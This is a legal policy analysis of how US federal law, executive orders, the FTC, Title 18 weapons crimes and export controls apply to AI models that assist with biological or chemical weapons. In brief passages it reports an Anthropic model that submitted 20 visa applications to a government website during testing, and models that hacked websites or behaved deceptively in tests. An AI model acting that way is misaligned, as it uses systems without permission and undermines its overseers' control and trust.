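Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but pulled back because he worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

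The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a two-part process. In the first part, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". In the second, a developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies and, if so, offer federal agencies access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can then choose together which partners get early access, so that organizations such as power grid operators and hospitals can fix weaknesses in their software first.

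The order does not mention biology or chemistry. A general model could still qualify because of its hacking ability. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates at its most serious level for cybersecurity, would be an obvious candidate, and nothing in the order stops agencies from asking it about pathogens once they have access. A biological model that designs viral proteins but cannot hack would not qualify.

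Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In a social media post quoted in the law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House denied that it was conducting any oversight of AI models.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the framework as "voluntary in form" but with mandatory implications. The government is a large customer for AI and can create difficulties for a company in other ways, so a developer may be reluctant to decline an invitation from the NSA even though it can lawfully do so. That pressure is strongest on companies that want federal contracts and much weaker on a small developer that publishes open weights.

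Outsiders cannot easily judge how well agencies have carried out the order because the benchmark is classified and the order does not call for a public list of covered models or participating developers.

### The September accord and the October mandate

The administration's next step did mention biological and chemical threats. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he ordered agencies to adopt it the same day and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.)

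Under the accord, a company should monitor its models during training and deployment for risks that include biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. On paper, the accord goes further than California or New York law, neither of which requires an outside audit, and it starts earlier than the Illinois audits due in 2028.

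Illinois can fine a company that skips its audit, but the accord creates no regulatory requirement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Ten days later, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had announced days before, responded to a disclosure by Anthropic. The company had told the State Department that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. None went through. The task force declared that all AI companies must immediately notify the government of such incidents and fix them, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI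 reporting mandate*. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

A White House task force needs a statute to create a legal duty for private companies, and Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act. If the administration invoked that act again, or wrote the duty into federal contracts, the duty would have legal force. Companies may well comply in the meantime, since few would want to stand out by staying silent.

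It is unclear whether the mandate covers weapons assistance, because it was a response to models that used computer systems without permission. A chatbot that explains a step in making a toxin to a user who asked has not accessed any system without permission, though an official could reasonably call the episode a security incident. A federal duty to report failed weapons plots would fill part of the gap in the state acts' reporting rules, but the administration would need to define which incidents count and find legal authority to require the reports.

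### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed a separate order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous, and agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal funding from states that had them.

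These federal actions did not repeal any state law. An executive order is mainly an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so it does not preempt a state statute by itself. It can help displace state law when an agency uses power delegated by Congress, for example to issue a valid regulation that conflicts with a state rule. Congress has not given any agency a general power to regulate frontier models. A developer can follow the voluntary process set up by the June 2026 order while also complying with SB 53, so there is no conflict that would lead a court to set the state law aside.

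The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that existing law forbids what a state has done. It could argue that a state burdens interstate commerce when it regulates a product sold nationwide. That argument looks weak against SB 53, which treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The task force could also argue that requiring safety reports compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. This is probably the more serious threat to disclosure laws.

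The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department has intervened in xAI's case against Colorado, but that case concerns algorithmic discrimination. A ruling against Colorado might supply arguments against the frontier acts, but it would not suspend them. A developer that stopped publishing its framework because of the December order could still be fined, though bills in Congress could change that.

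### The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike CAISI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a binding statute and the power to demand documents. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the demands cover documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency plans to make senior executives testify. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News and that the investigation began in the summer.

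The investigation followed incidents in which models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Curi does not mention weapons, but a demand for records on safeguards and marketing could easily reveal that what a company told the public about its biology filters differed from what its engineers knew.

The FTC could treat that gap as deception, much as a state attorney general could. Its longstanding policy presumes that a company's express claims matter to buyers, which answers the objection that ordinary customers don't care about biology filters. The claim could come from an advertisement, a system card or one of the frameworks that state law requires companies to publish, so the state acts give the FTC more promises to enforce. The accord is a weaker source because signing a statement about what companies *should* do is not quite a promise to do it.

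If the company promised nothing, the FTC would need to argue that releasing the model was unfair. The statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers, so the agency would not have to wait for an attack. A criminal's involvement does not necessarily defeat the claim either. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency pursue a hotel company whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal guests' card details. But the guests were Wyndham's customers, so the case would help the FTC less if an attack injured bystanders.

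The FTC's recent conduct makes an unfairness case even less likely. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving users the means to produce fake reviews, and obtained an order against the company. In December 2025 it set the order aside, citing the AI Action Plan and objecting to condemning a tool merely because someone might misuse it. Helping with a nerve agent is far more serious than writing fake reviews, but the developer's lawyers would cite the decision.

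For a first offence of this kind, the FTC generally cannot impose a fine. Instead, it obtains an order telling the company what to do, often for 20 years, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Such an order could require a company to test its biology filter every month and keep the results. That would be a binding federal duty about weapons safeguards, but only for that company. The order's terms would have to be precise. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order that essentially told a medical laboratory to have reasonable data security, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. A precise standard for refusing weapons requests would be harder to write than one for passwords.

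The FTC's power over corporations also covers only those that operate for their own or their members' profit, which excludes most university laboratories that release biological models.

### The arrested novice under federal AI policy

In the first test case, CAISI may have tested the company's chatbot before the novice used it, and may have found that the filters were easy to defeat. The company could still have lawfully released it. The June 2026 order would have brought the model to the NSA's attention only if it was also good at hacking and its developer chose to take part.

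Suppose a safety reviewer at the company then finds the conversation in the logs a week before the arrest. The October mandate might require an immediate report to the government, and a sensible company would call the FBI whether or not it did. But the company could respond to the mandate by saying that its systems worked normally, that no model had accessed anything without permission, and that nobody has explained which law it would be breaking.

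After the arrest, the FTC would compare the company's public claims with its records. If its website said that the chatbot blocks requests for help with biological weapons, but internal tests showed that it failed to block one in five, the agency would have a plausible deception case without having to show that anyone was injured. If the company had published the one-in-five figure, the FTC would have little basis for that case, even though the chatbot would have given the novice the same help. The FTC would have even less basis for a case against a competitor that refused CAISI's tests and said nothing in public about weapons.

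## Federal crimes on biological and chemical weapons

Federal criminal law forbids making or possessing a biological or chemical weapon, and sometimes forbids helping another person do so. Unlike most federal AI policy, these laws apply to everyone, whatever the size of the company or its model, and prosecutors can use most of them before an attack has hurt anyone. But prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew or intended, which is usually easier for the person building a weapon than for the company whose model helped.

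Five sections of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* matter most for weapons assistance.

| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175(a) | Developing, making, acquiring or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or assisting a foreign state or an organisation to do so | Knowledge | Life |
| 175(b) | Possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knowledge | 10 years |
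| 229 | Developing, making, acquiring, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or assisting anyone to do so | Knowledge | Any term of years; death or life imprisonment if someone dies |
| 842(p) | Teaching or distributing information on making or using a weapon of mass destruction | Intent that it serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient plans to use it for one | 20 years |
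| 2339A | Giving material support to listed crimes, including those in sections 175 and 229 | Knowledge or intent that the support will help to prepare or commit the crime | 15 years; life if someone dies |
| 2 | Aiding, abetting, counselling or inducing any federal crime | Intent that the crime succeed | The same as for the crime itself |

The weapons in section 175 are physical. The U.S. Code defines a biological agent as a harmful microorganism or infectious substance, or a component of one, including a synthesised component. Neither a written plan nor a DNA sequence on a screen fits this definition, so a prosecutor would have to treat a model's output as help with someone else's crime, as under the state weapons laws.

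### Helping an organisation and helping anyone

Section 175 covers a person who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization" to obtain a biological weapon. Another section of Title 18 defines an organisation as a person other than an individual. A company would therefore break section 175 directly if it knowingly helped a terrorist group to grow a pathogen, but not if it knowingly helped a lone attacker to do so. Two friends plotting together might count as an association, and so as an organisation, but their helper's lawyers would contest that.

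Section 229, which has no such limit, makes it a federal crime knowingly "to assist or induce, in any way, any person" to violate the ban on chemical weapons.

The difference probably comes from the treaties behind the two laws. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries from helping states and international organisations make biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, finished two decades later, forbids them from helping anyone make chemical weapons. Congress wrote each law to carry out its treaty and seems to have kept the treaty's wording, rather than deciding that individuals needed less attention under the biological weapons law.

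Prosecutors can also bring an accomplice charge under section 2 against someone who helps a lone attacker with a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* confirms that this charge, like state law generally, requires the helper to have embraced the crime and not just known about it. A helper who knew of the plan but was indifferent to it has a better defence to that charge than to one under section 229, whose text requires only knowledge.

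Courts might read section 229 more narrowly than its text. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in Istanbul sued social media companies for letting the group use their platforms. The law they relied on covers anyone who aids and abets by "knowingly providing substantial assistance", but the Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing, as Just Security notes, and ruled for the companies. A developer would ask courts to read "assist" in section 229 the same way. Prosecutors could answer that *Taamneh* was a civil case about a statute containing the words "aids and abets", which section 229 leaves out, and that the phrase "in any way" in section 229 suggests a broad meaning.

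The U.S. Supreme Court case *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is closer to the situation of a company that knows some of its customers are criminals. Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew certain dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling through the same channels. The Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting, partly because it had not tied the makers to particular illegal sales. An AI company could similarly argue that a system card predicting some misuse by unidentified people does not tie the company to particular crimes.

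### *Bond v. United States*

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant. Over several months she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and front doorknob. The friend usually noticed them, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229, and she received a six-year sentence.

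Read literally, section 229 covers what Bond did. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on living things, and exempts only peaceful and other permitted purposes. But the Supreme Court overturned her conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such a broad definition would turn many poisonings with household chemicals into federal chemical weapons cases, though the Constitution normally leaves such crimes to the states. The Court would not assume that Congress intended this without a clear statement, so it held that section 229 does not reach a purely local crime like Bond's. Three justices thought the text plainly covered her conduct, but agreed with the outcome because they believed Congress lacked the power to punish it.

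The Court said that its decision would not disturb federal prosecutions for assassination, terrorism or "acts with the potential to cause mass suffering", so section 229 still covers a plot to release a nerve agent in a railway station. It is less clear whether it covers someone who asks a chatbot how to poison a dozen colleagues. That person intends more harm than Bond did, but uses a common chemical in one workplace for a private grudge. If a court called that a local crime, anyone who helped could not be charged with assisting a violation of section 229. Prosecutors would then need another federal offence or a state charge, and the state weapons crimes cover plots against a single victim.

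*Bond* has had less effect on biological cases. Cheng Le tried to buy ricin, a plant toxin, on a hidden online marketplace from an FBI agent posing as a seller. He challenged his conviction under section 175 by citing *Bond*, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2018.

### Instructions and expert advice

Section 842(p) comes closest to a federal ban on weapons instructions. It applies to anyone who teaches the making or use of a weapon of mass destruction, or distributes "information pertaining to, in whole or in part, the manufacture or use" of one. The U.S. Code sets out two forms of the crime, which require different states of mind.

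The intent version requires that the speaker intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence. The speaker need not have a particular recipient in mind, so a person who posts instructions on a public forum hoping a stranger will carry out an attack is guilty. The knowledge version does not require that intent, but the speaker must know that the particular person receiving the information intends to use it for such a crime. A teacher who explains a dangerous reaction to a class of 200, suspecting that one student may misuse it, is not guilty under either version.

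Congress passed the provision in 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* recounts that passage took three Congresses, partly because of concerns about free speech, and that a Justice Department report on how easily people could find such instructions helped the bill pass. The mental-state requirements largely reflect those free-speech concerns, which also affect any attempt to loosen the requirements.

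The phrase "federal crime of violence" narrows the offence further. Courts usually take it to mean a crime that has the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force as an element. The Supreme Court has held that poisoning someone counts as force, but merely possessing a poison may not. Suppose a chemist teaches a buyer to make a nerve agent, knowing that the buyer means to keep it as a trophy. The buyer is breaking section 229, but the chemist is probably not breaking section 842(p).

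Section 2339A would cover that chemist, because it lists sections 175 and 229 and does not require violence. Prosecutors use it mainly against people who help terrorists, but *Terrorist Material Support* (Doyle, 2023), a guide for Congress, explains that the supported crime need not have a terrorist purpose. The crime also need not take place, since helping someone prepare for it is enough.

The definition of support in section 2339A fits a chatbot well. It includes any service, and specifically "expert advice or assistance", which means advice derived from scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. This is a lower bar than the "expert-level assistance" in the state AI acts, because even a simple laboratory tip that every graduate student knows derives from scientific knowledge. Training also counts if it teaches a specific skill rather than general knowledge. The section does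 not exclude publicly available information, so a person who knowingly gives a bomb-maker information from a textbook could be providing support. AI developers are protected because the provider must know or intend that the support will go toward one of the listed crimes.

### What a company knows

An AI model can't itself meet the legal requirement of a guilty mind. Federal criminal laws apply to "whoever" does something, and by statute that word normally includes individuals, companies and associations, but not software. If a model writes in its hidden reasoning that the user seems to want to hurt people, and then helps anyway, that text could be important evidence, but it would not satisfy the requirement. No court appears to have convicted a company by treating a model's output as the company's own knowledge. A lone user also cannot conspire with a chatbot, because conspiracy requires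 an agreement with another person.

People who use software as a tool remain responsible for what it does. Section 2 also punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if they did it directly. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, this covers someone who acts through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". A user who tells an AI agent to order ingredients for a weapon has therefore tried to acquire them, and an engineer who builds a chatbot to train poisoners can't escape responsibility on the grounds that the chatbot did the training.

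Prosecutors normally need a guilty employee to convict the company. A corporation is liable for crimes that its staff commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, a rule that Just Security traces to a 1909 Supreme Court case about illegal railway rebates. A manager who keeps a dangerous customer's account open to protect a large contract is acting for the company's benefit, but an engineer who secretly gives an extremist friend an unfiltered model probably is not.

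The knowledge may also be scattered among several employees. One reviewer might notice that a user keeps asking about a toxin, while someone in customer support reads the same user's threats against a former employer, and neither knows what the other has seen. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew when deciding whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. Other courts have been wary of this method, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected it in a civil fraud case. The method is weakest where the crime requires a purpose, because combining several employees' innocent purposes does not establish a guilty one.

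Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat a company as knowing a fact if the company believed the fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Supreme Court set out that test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) and said that recklessness doesn't meet it. If a company's lawyers heard that an account probably belonged to a bomb-maker and ordered staff to delete its flagged conversations unread, that would be strong evidence of wilful blindness. A company that reads only one in fifty flagged conversations because it has too few reviewers may be careless or even reckless, but it has formed no belief about the users whose conversations it hasn't read.

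This gives companies an incentive not to monitor their users. A developer that monitors closely is more likely to have an employee who learns of a plot, so it runs more criminal risk than a competitor that keeps no logs. That risk is small in practice, because the developer can close the account and call the FBI once it learns of the plot. But the criminal law gives the competitor hardly any reason to start monitoring.

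### The employee who reads the conversation

Suppose a safety reviewer sees in a flagged conversation that a user is trying to make a nerve agent. If the reviewer closes the account and reports the user, nobody at the company has committed a crime. If the reviewer is honestly unsure what the user is doing, probably still nobody has, because suspecting a user's purpose is not the same as knowing it. Anthropic had similar doubts about the biological cases it disclosed in September.

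Federal law does not generally require people to report crimes, but a reviewer who is convinced that the user is planning an attack and does nothing faces greater legal risk. The developer's servers keep answering the user's questions after someone with authority over the account knows what the answers are for. Prosecutors could argue that from then on the company was knowingly providing a service under section 2339A and knowingly assisting under section 229. Section 842(p) would also fit, since the company would be distributing information to someone it knew was planning violence. If the weapon were biological and the user acted alone, section 175's own assistance clause would not apply, and section 2 would require proof that someone at the company wanted the plot to succeed.

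The reviewer's personal guilt is harder to establish than the company's. A contractor who can only forward flags to a supervisor has not provided the user with anything. A supervisor who reads the flag and writes back to leave the account alone because it is on the enterprise plan has decided to let the help continue. Defence lawyers would argue that even this is a failure to act rather than an act of assistance, and the courts have not settled how that distinction applies to an automated service that continues until someone stops it.

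Deleting the logs afterwards would increase the legal risk. A person who knows that someone has committed a federal crime and helps the offender avoid arrest is an accessory after the fact, and faces up to half the offender's maximum prison term, or 15 years if the maximum is life. Destroying evidence is also a separate crime.

A convicted company faces a fine rather than prison. Doyle gives the usual maximum fine for an organisation under section 2339A as $500,000, half of what California can seek for one breach of a safety framework, though a court can instead impose a fine of twice the gain or loss from the crime. For chemical weapons, the attorney general can choose to bring a civil suit, with a penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. The government must still prove the same violation, including knowledge, but only has to show that it was more likely than not. A 1998 law also lets the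 president, after a hearing, suspend the export privileges of anyone who has violated section 229, which could cost a developer with customers around the world far more than the fine.

### Nuclear secrets and biological materials

Nuclear law treats information differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, or on producing the nuclear material for them, unless the government has declassified it. The restriction applies as soon as the information exists, even if a private person worked it out alone, so lawyers call it "born secret". By contrast, the ordinary classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

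In 1979 the government invoked the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had relied on interviews and public sources. A judge temporarily blocked publication, and the government abandoned the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

On this view, a chatbot that worked out part of a warhead design from published physics could produce restricted data without access to any secret information. Anyone who disclosed the answer with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States could face ten years in prison. "Reason to believe" is easier to prove than the knowledge or intent that section 842(p) requires. If the same chatbot worked out how to make a pathogen spread more easily, no comparable law would make the answer secret. A university could publish it, subject to export rules and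 the conditions of its funding.

Congress controls biological materials through the select agent rules, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture administer. The rules list dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register before it can possess them, and it must keep them secure and limit access to people who have passed an FBI check. The rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and they require approval for certain risky experiments. They don't stop anyone from describing a listed pathogen or publishing its genome. They also don't cover nerve agents or ordinary industrial chemicals.

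Congress also required less proof of guilt for crimes involving materials. Under section 175b, a person who transfers a select agent commits a crime if they had "reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient was not registered. A supplier can therefore go to prison for up to five years without knowing of any plot. Suppliers can comply simply by checking the recipient's registration, but there is no similar register of people whom a chatbot may tell about virology.

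The nuclear approach would work poorly for biology. Governments created most of the early knowledge about atomic weapons in their own laboratories and kept it secret, while the facts that matter for biological weapons come from hospitals, universities and drug companies, which need to share them to treat disease. A rule that made all research on dangerous pathogens secret from the start would obstruct vaccine development and would not remove the existing literature from the internet. A narrower rule covering a small class of findings with no medical use is easier to defend, but its drafters would have to describe those findings without revealing them.

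### The four test cases under federal criminal law

The arrested novice can be guilty of an attempt under section 175 or 229. Doyle explains that an attempt requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step toward it, and that preparation alone is not enough. Weeks of questions to a chatbot might not be a substantial step by themselves, but asking the questions and then buying the ingredients and equipment probably would be. The novice would have no defence if the chatbot's instructions contained an error and could never have worked. The company's position depends on whether anyone there knew. If the filters failed without alerting anyone and nobody read the conversation, none of the five sections applies to the company, however much the model helped.

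**The home user** faces the same charges as the novice. The model's developer can't know what any particular user intends. If the developer's tests showed serious uplift and millions of people then downloaded the model, prosecutors might argue that the developer knew at least one of them would misuse it. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* both weigh against convicting anyone on that kind of statistical knowledge. The Justice Department does not seem inclined to bring such a case. The acting head of its criminal division said in an August 2025 speech about digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". Just Security expects that position to apply to AI as well.

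The result would be different for someone who intended harm, such as a person who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, trains it further on weapons literature, and posts it to an extremist forum with a message urging members to use it. The intent version of section 842(p) would not require prosecutors to identify a reader. The defendant might argue that a file of numbers is not "information pertaining to" a weapon, but that argument is weak when the file is advertised as a way to answer questions about weapons, because the statute includes the words "in whole or in part" and "by any means." The model's original developer would not be guilty of that person's offense.

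A person who uses a biological model to generate a dangerous design does not commit an offence under section 175 by doing so, because the design is not a biological agent. The user risks prosecution if they make the agent or take a substantial step toward making it as a weapon. Section 175 covers any harmful microorganism, including an engineered one, so it would cover a new virus even if the virus is not on the select agent list. Prosecutors who can't prove a plan to use the agent could charge the ten-year possession offence and argue that no peaceful purpose justified having it.

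A trained scientist with a plausible project could resist that argument, since the law protects "bona fide research". The investigation of Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, suggests how hard these cases can be. The FBI found bacteria and laboratory equipment in his home in 2004 and investigated him for bioterrorism. The bacteria were harmless and meant for an exhibition. A grand jury charged him only with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge dismissed the charges in 2008. The university laboratory that built the model would be guilty only if someone there knew of the user's plan or shared it.

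**The user abroad.** Section 175 applies outside the United States if the offender or the victim is an American national. Section 229 is similar, and also covers attacks on US government property. A foreign user who plans to attack other foreigners in another country may be outside the reach of both sections. Both still reach the AI company, because its staff and servers are in the United States. If an employee knew that the user was making a chemical weapon, prosecutors could argue that the company's assistance took place in the United States, even if no American court could try the user. If the user worked for a foreign state's biological weapons programme, the assistance clause of section 175 would also apply.

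The company would be easier to prosecute if the user belonged to a terrorist group. Section 2339B forbids knowingly giving material support to a foreign terrorist organisation, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, or life if a death results. Prosecutors would have to prove the company knew that the government had designated the group or that the group engaged in terrorism, but not that the company knew about any weapon. A company that knowingly kept such a group as a customer could be guilty even if the group used the chatbot only to translate newsletters.

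## Export controls on what a model tells a foreign user

Most weapons crimes depend on what someone at the company knew, but export controls can make a company liable for sending certain information to certain recipients even when nobody there knew about it. An answer about producing a dangerous virus might need a government licence if the reader is in Russia, but not if the reader is an American in the United States.

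### Which information the two regimes control

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and information, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. Both regimes control information as well as objects, under the term "technology" in the EAR and "technical data" in the ITAR.

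Each regime has a control list. Entries on the Commerce Department's list have codes known as Export Control Classification Numbers, or ECCNs.

| Entry | What it covers | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 1C351 | Human and animal pathogens, and toxins | EAR |
| ECCN 1C353 | Genetic elements and genetically modified organisms | EAR |
| ECCN 1C354 | Plant pathogens | EAR |
| ECCN 1C350 | Precursors, the chemicals from which people make chemical weapons | EAR |
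| ECCN 1E001 | Technology for developing or producing the items above | EAR |
| US Munitions List, Category XIV | Chemical warfare agents, biological agents modified for military use, and related technical data | ITAR |

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives examples of information the EAR control: proprietary knowledge of how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 strain of pandemic influenza, or ricin. Advice on weaponising anthrax could fall under the ITAR.

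The ITAR are much stricter than the EAR about who may receive the information. They require government authorisation for almost any export of technical data to a foreign person, and their exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude biological agents. Under the EAR, the need for a licence depends on the destination. Exporters can send some biological technology without a licence to the 43 mostly Western-allied members of the Australia Group, which coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports.

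### From a chatbot's answer to a violation

Export controls can apply to an answer only if it contains controlled information. Both regimes define that information by what it is for, regardless of who wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that a model's output can qualify just as an engineer's memo can. The information must also be specific to a controlled item. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that controls on technology cover only what is "required" to give a listed item its controlled characteristics. Advice on keeping a cell culture free of mould probably falls outside the controls because it applies to thousands of harmless experiments, while an explanation of why one step in producing a listed virus keeps failing is probably covered. Novices may need the general advice more, but no control list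 mentions it.

The developer can next argue that the information was already public. The EAR exclude "published" information, which is information the public can get and pass on without restriction, including from an open website. The ITAR's "public domain" exclusion is narrower. It covers particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that scientists ordinarily publish, so a fact from an obscure website may be exempt from the EAR but still subject to the ITAR.

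Plans assembled from scattered public facts raise the same dispute under export controls as under the state AI acts. Just Security argues that such plans can be controlled information. It also argues that an answer doesn't count as published just because the chatbot is open to everyone, since the model writes each answer for one person. Both points seem right.

The information must then reach a foreign person. An ordinary export is a transmission out of the United States. A deemed export, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. US citizens, permanent residents, and people with refugee status or asylum are not foreign persons. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, release includes "oral or written exchanges" of technology with a foreign person, which describes a chat with a model fairly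 well. For dual nationals, the EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR count every country where the person has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a compliance guide for its researchers.

The exporter is harder to identify. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of items abroad. Just Security argues that this is the company that built and deployed the model, because only that company can filter answers or screen users, and the foreign user is merely the recipient. A developer might cite another sentence in § 734.15, which requires authorisation for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person", and argue that a foreign user who defeats a filter needed the licence. That sentence seems aimed at people such as password thieves,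 and it does not excuse whoever was holding the information. It could still lead an official to treat a company with good filters more leniently.

Strict liability applies to civil violations, so the government does not have to prove that the company knew what its model said or to whom. Just Security adds that the developer would not automatically be excused if a user tricked the model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 per violation before inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation and go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

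A developer would struggle to apply these rules to each answer. Specialists can spend hours classifying one document, and they also need to know the recipient's nationality and location, which users can easily misstate. Blocking everything that either regime might control would make a model much less useful for aerospace, semiconductor and vaccine work. The government would also have difficulty finding violations, because a chat involves no shipment to inspect. According to Just Security, neither agency has issued authoritative guidance on model outputs, so developers face legal liability but nobody knows when an agency would pursue it.

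### The Law Reform Institute tests

The Law Reform Institute, a legal policy organisation where Khawam and Schnabel both work, tested whether models produce controlled information. Its team included an expert who used to analyse for the State Department whether particular items fell under ITAR. The team asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

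The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around safeguards, so a determined user might have obtained more. But they meant the exercise as a proof of concept and did not measure how often the models gave such answers. Nobody checked whether the information was correct by building anything from it. "Probably controlled" was the team's judgement, and the State Department has the final say on classification.

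The results are weaker evidence about biological and chemical weapons than they first appear. The institute has not disclosed which categories it tested, to avoid guiding people who want to evade the rules. Developers train their models and build filters to refuse weapons questions about pathogens and nerve agents, but may have paid far less attention to radar parts. A model could therefore fail this test on military electronics and still refuse every question about anthrax. The tests still make it hard for a developer to claim that its product could never export anything.

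### Weapons end uses and support by US persons

The control lists leave out ordinary equipment, common chemicals and general know-how, which can all help to make a weapon. The EAR have catch-all rules for these. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires a licence to export any item subject to the EAR, to any country, if the exporter knows that someone will use it to design, develop, produce or stockpile a chemical or biological weapon anywhere in the world. The usual EAR licence exceptions do not apply. The rule does not cover published information, which is not subject to the EAR.

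The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* covers conduct instead of items. It bans any US person from giving "support" to the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons "in or by any country or destination worldwide". US persons include companies and anyone physically in the country, and support includes performing any service "you know may assist or benefit" that work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the ban applies even when the underlying technology is foreign, open source or published. A company that knowingly coached a weapon-maker could not defend itself by showing that all the information it gave was already published.

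Knowledge has a broader meaning under the EAR than in most criminal law. According to a note from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), it includes "reason to know" as well as positive knowledge. CSET adds that awareness of a high probability is enough, and that deliberately avoiding the facts does not protect an exporter. Under BIS guidance, exporters should also resolve suspicious circumstances, called red flags, before going ahead. A safety reviewer who thinks a user is very probably making a toxin may therefore meet the knowledge standard in section 744.6 without knowing enough to be convicted under the weapons statutes.

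The more sensible reading of "may assist or benefit" is that a company must know of actual weapons work, after which it is enough that its service might help. Read literally, the phrase could cover far more. A developer whose system card states that the model could significantly help novices knows that its service *may* benefit weapon-makers somewhere, but an electricity company knows the same about its own service. A regulator who wanted a broader duty would find some support in the text, but a court would probably not accept that reading.

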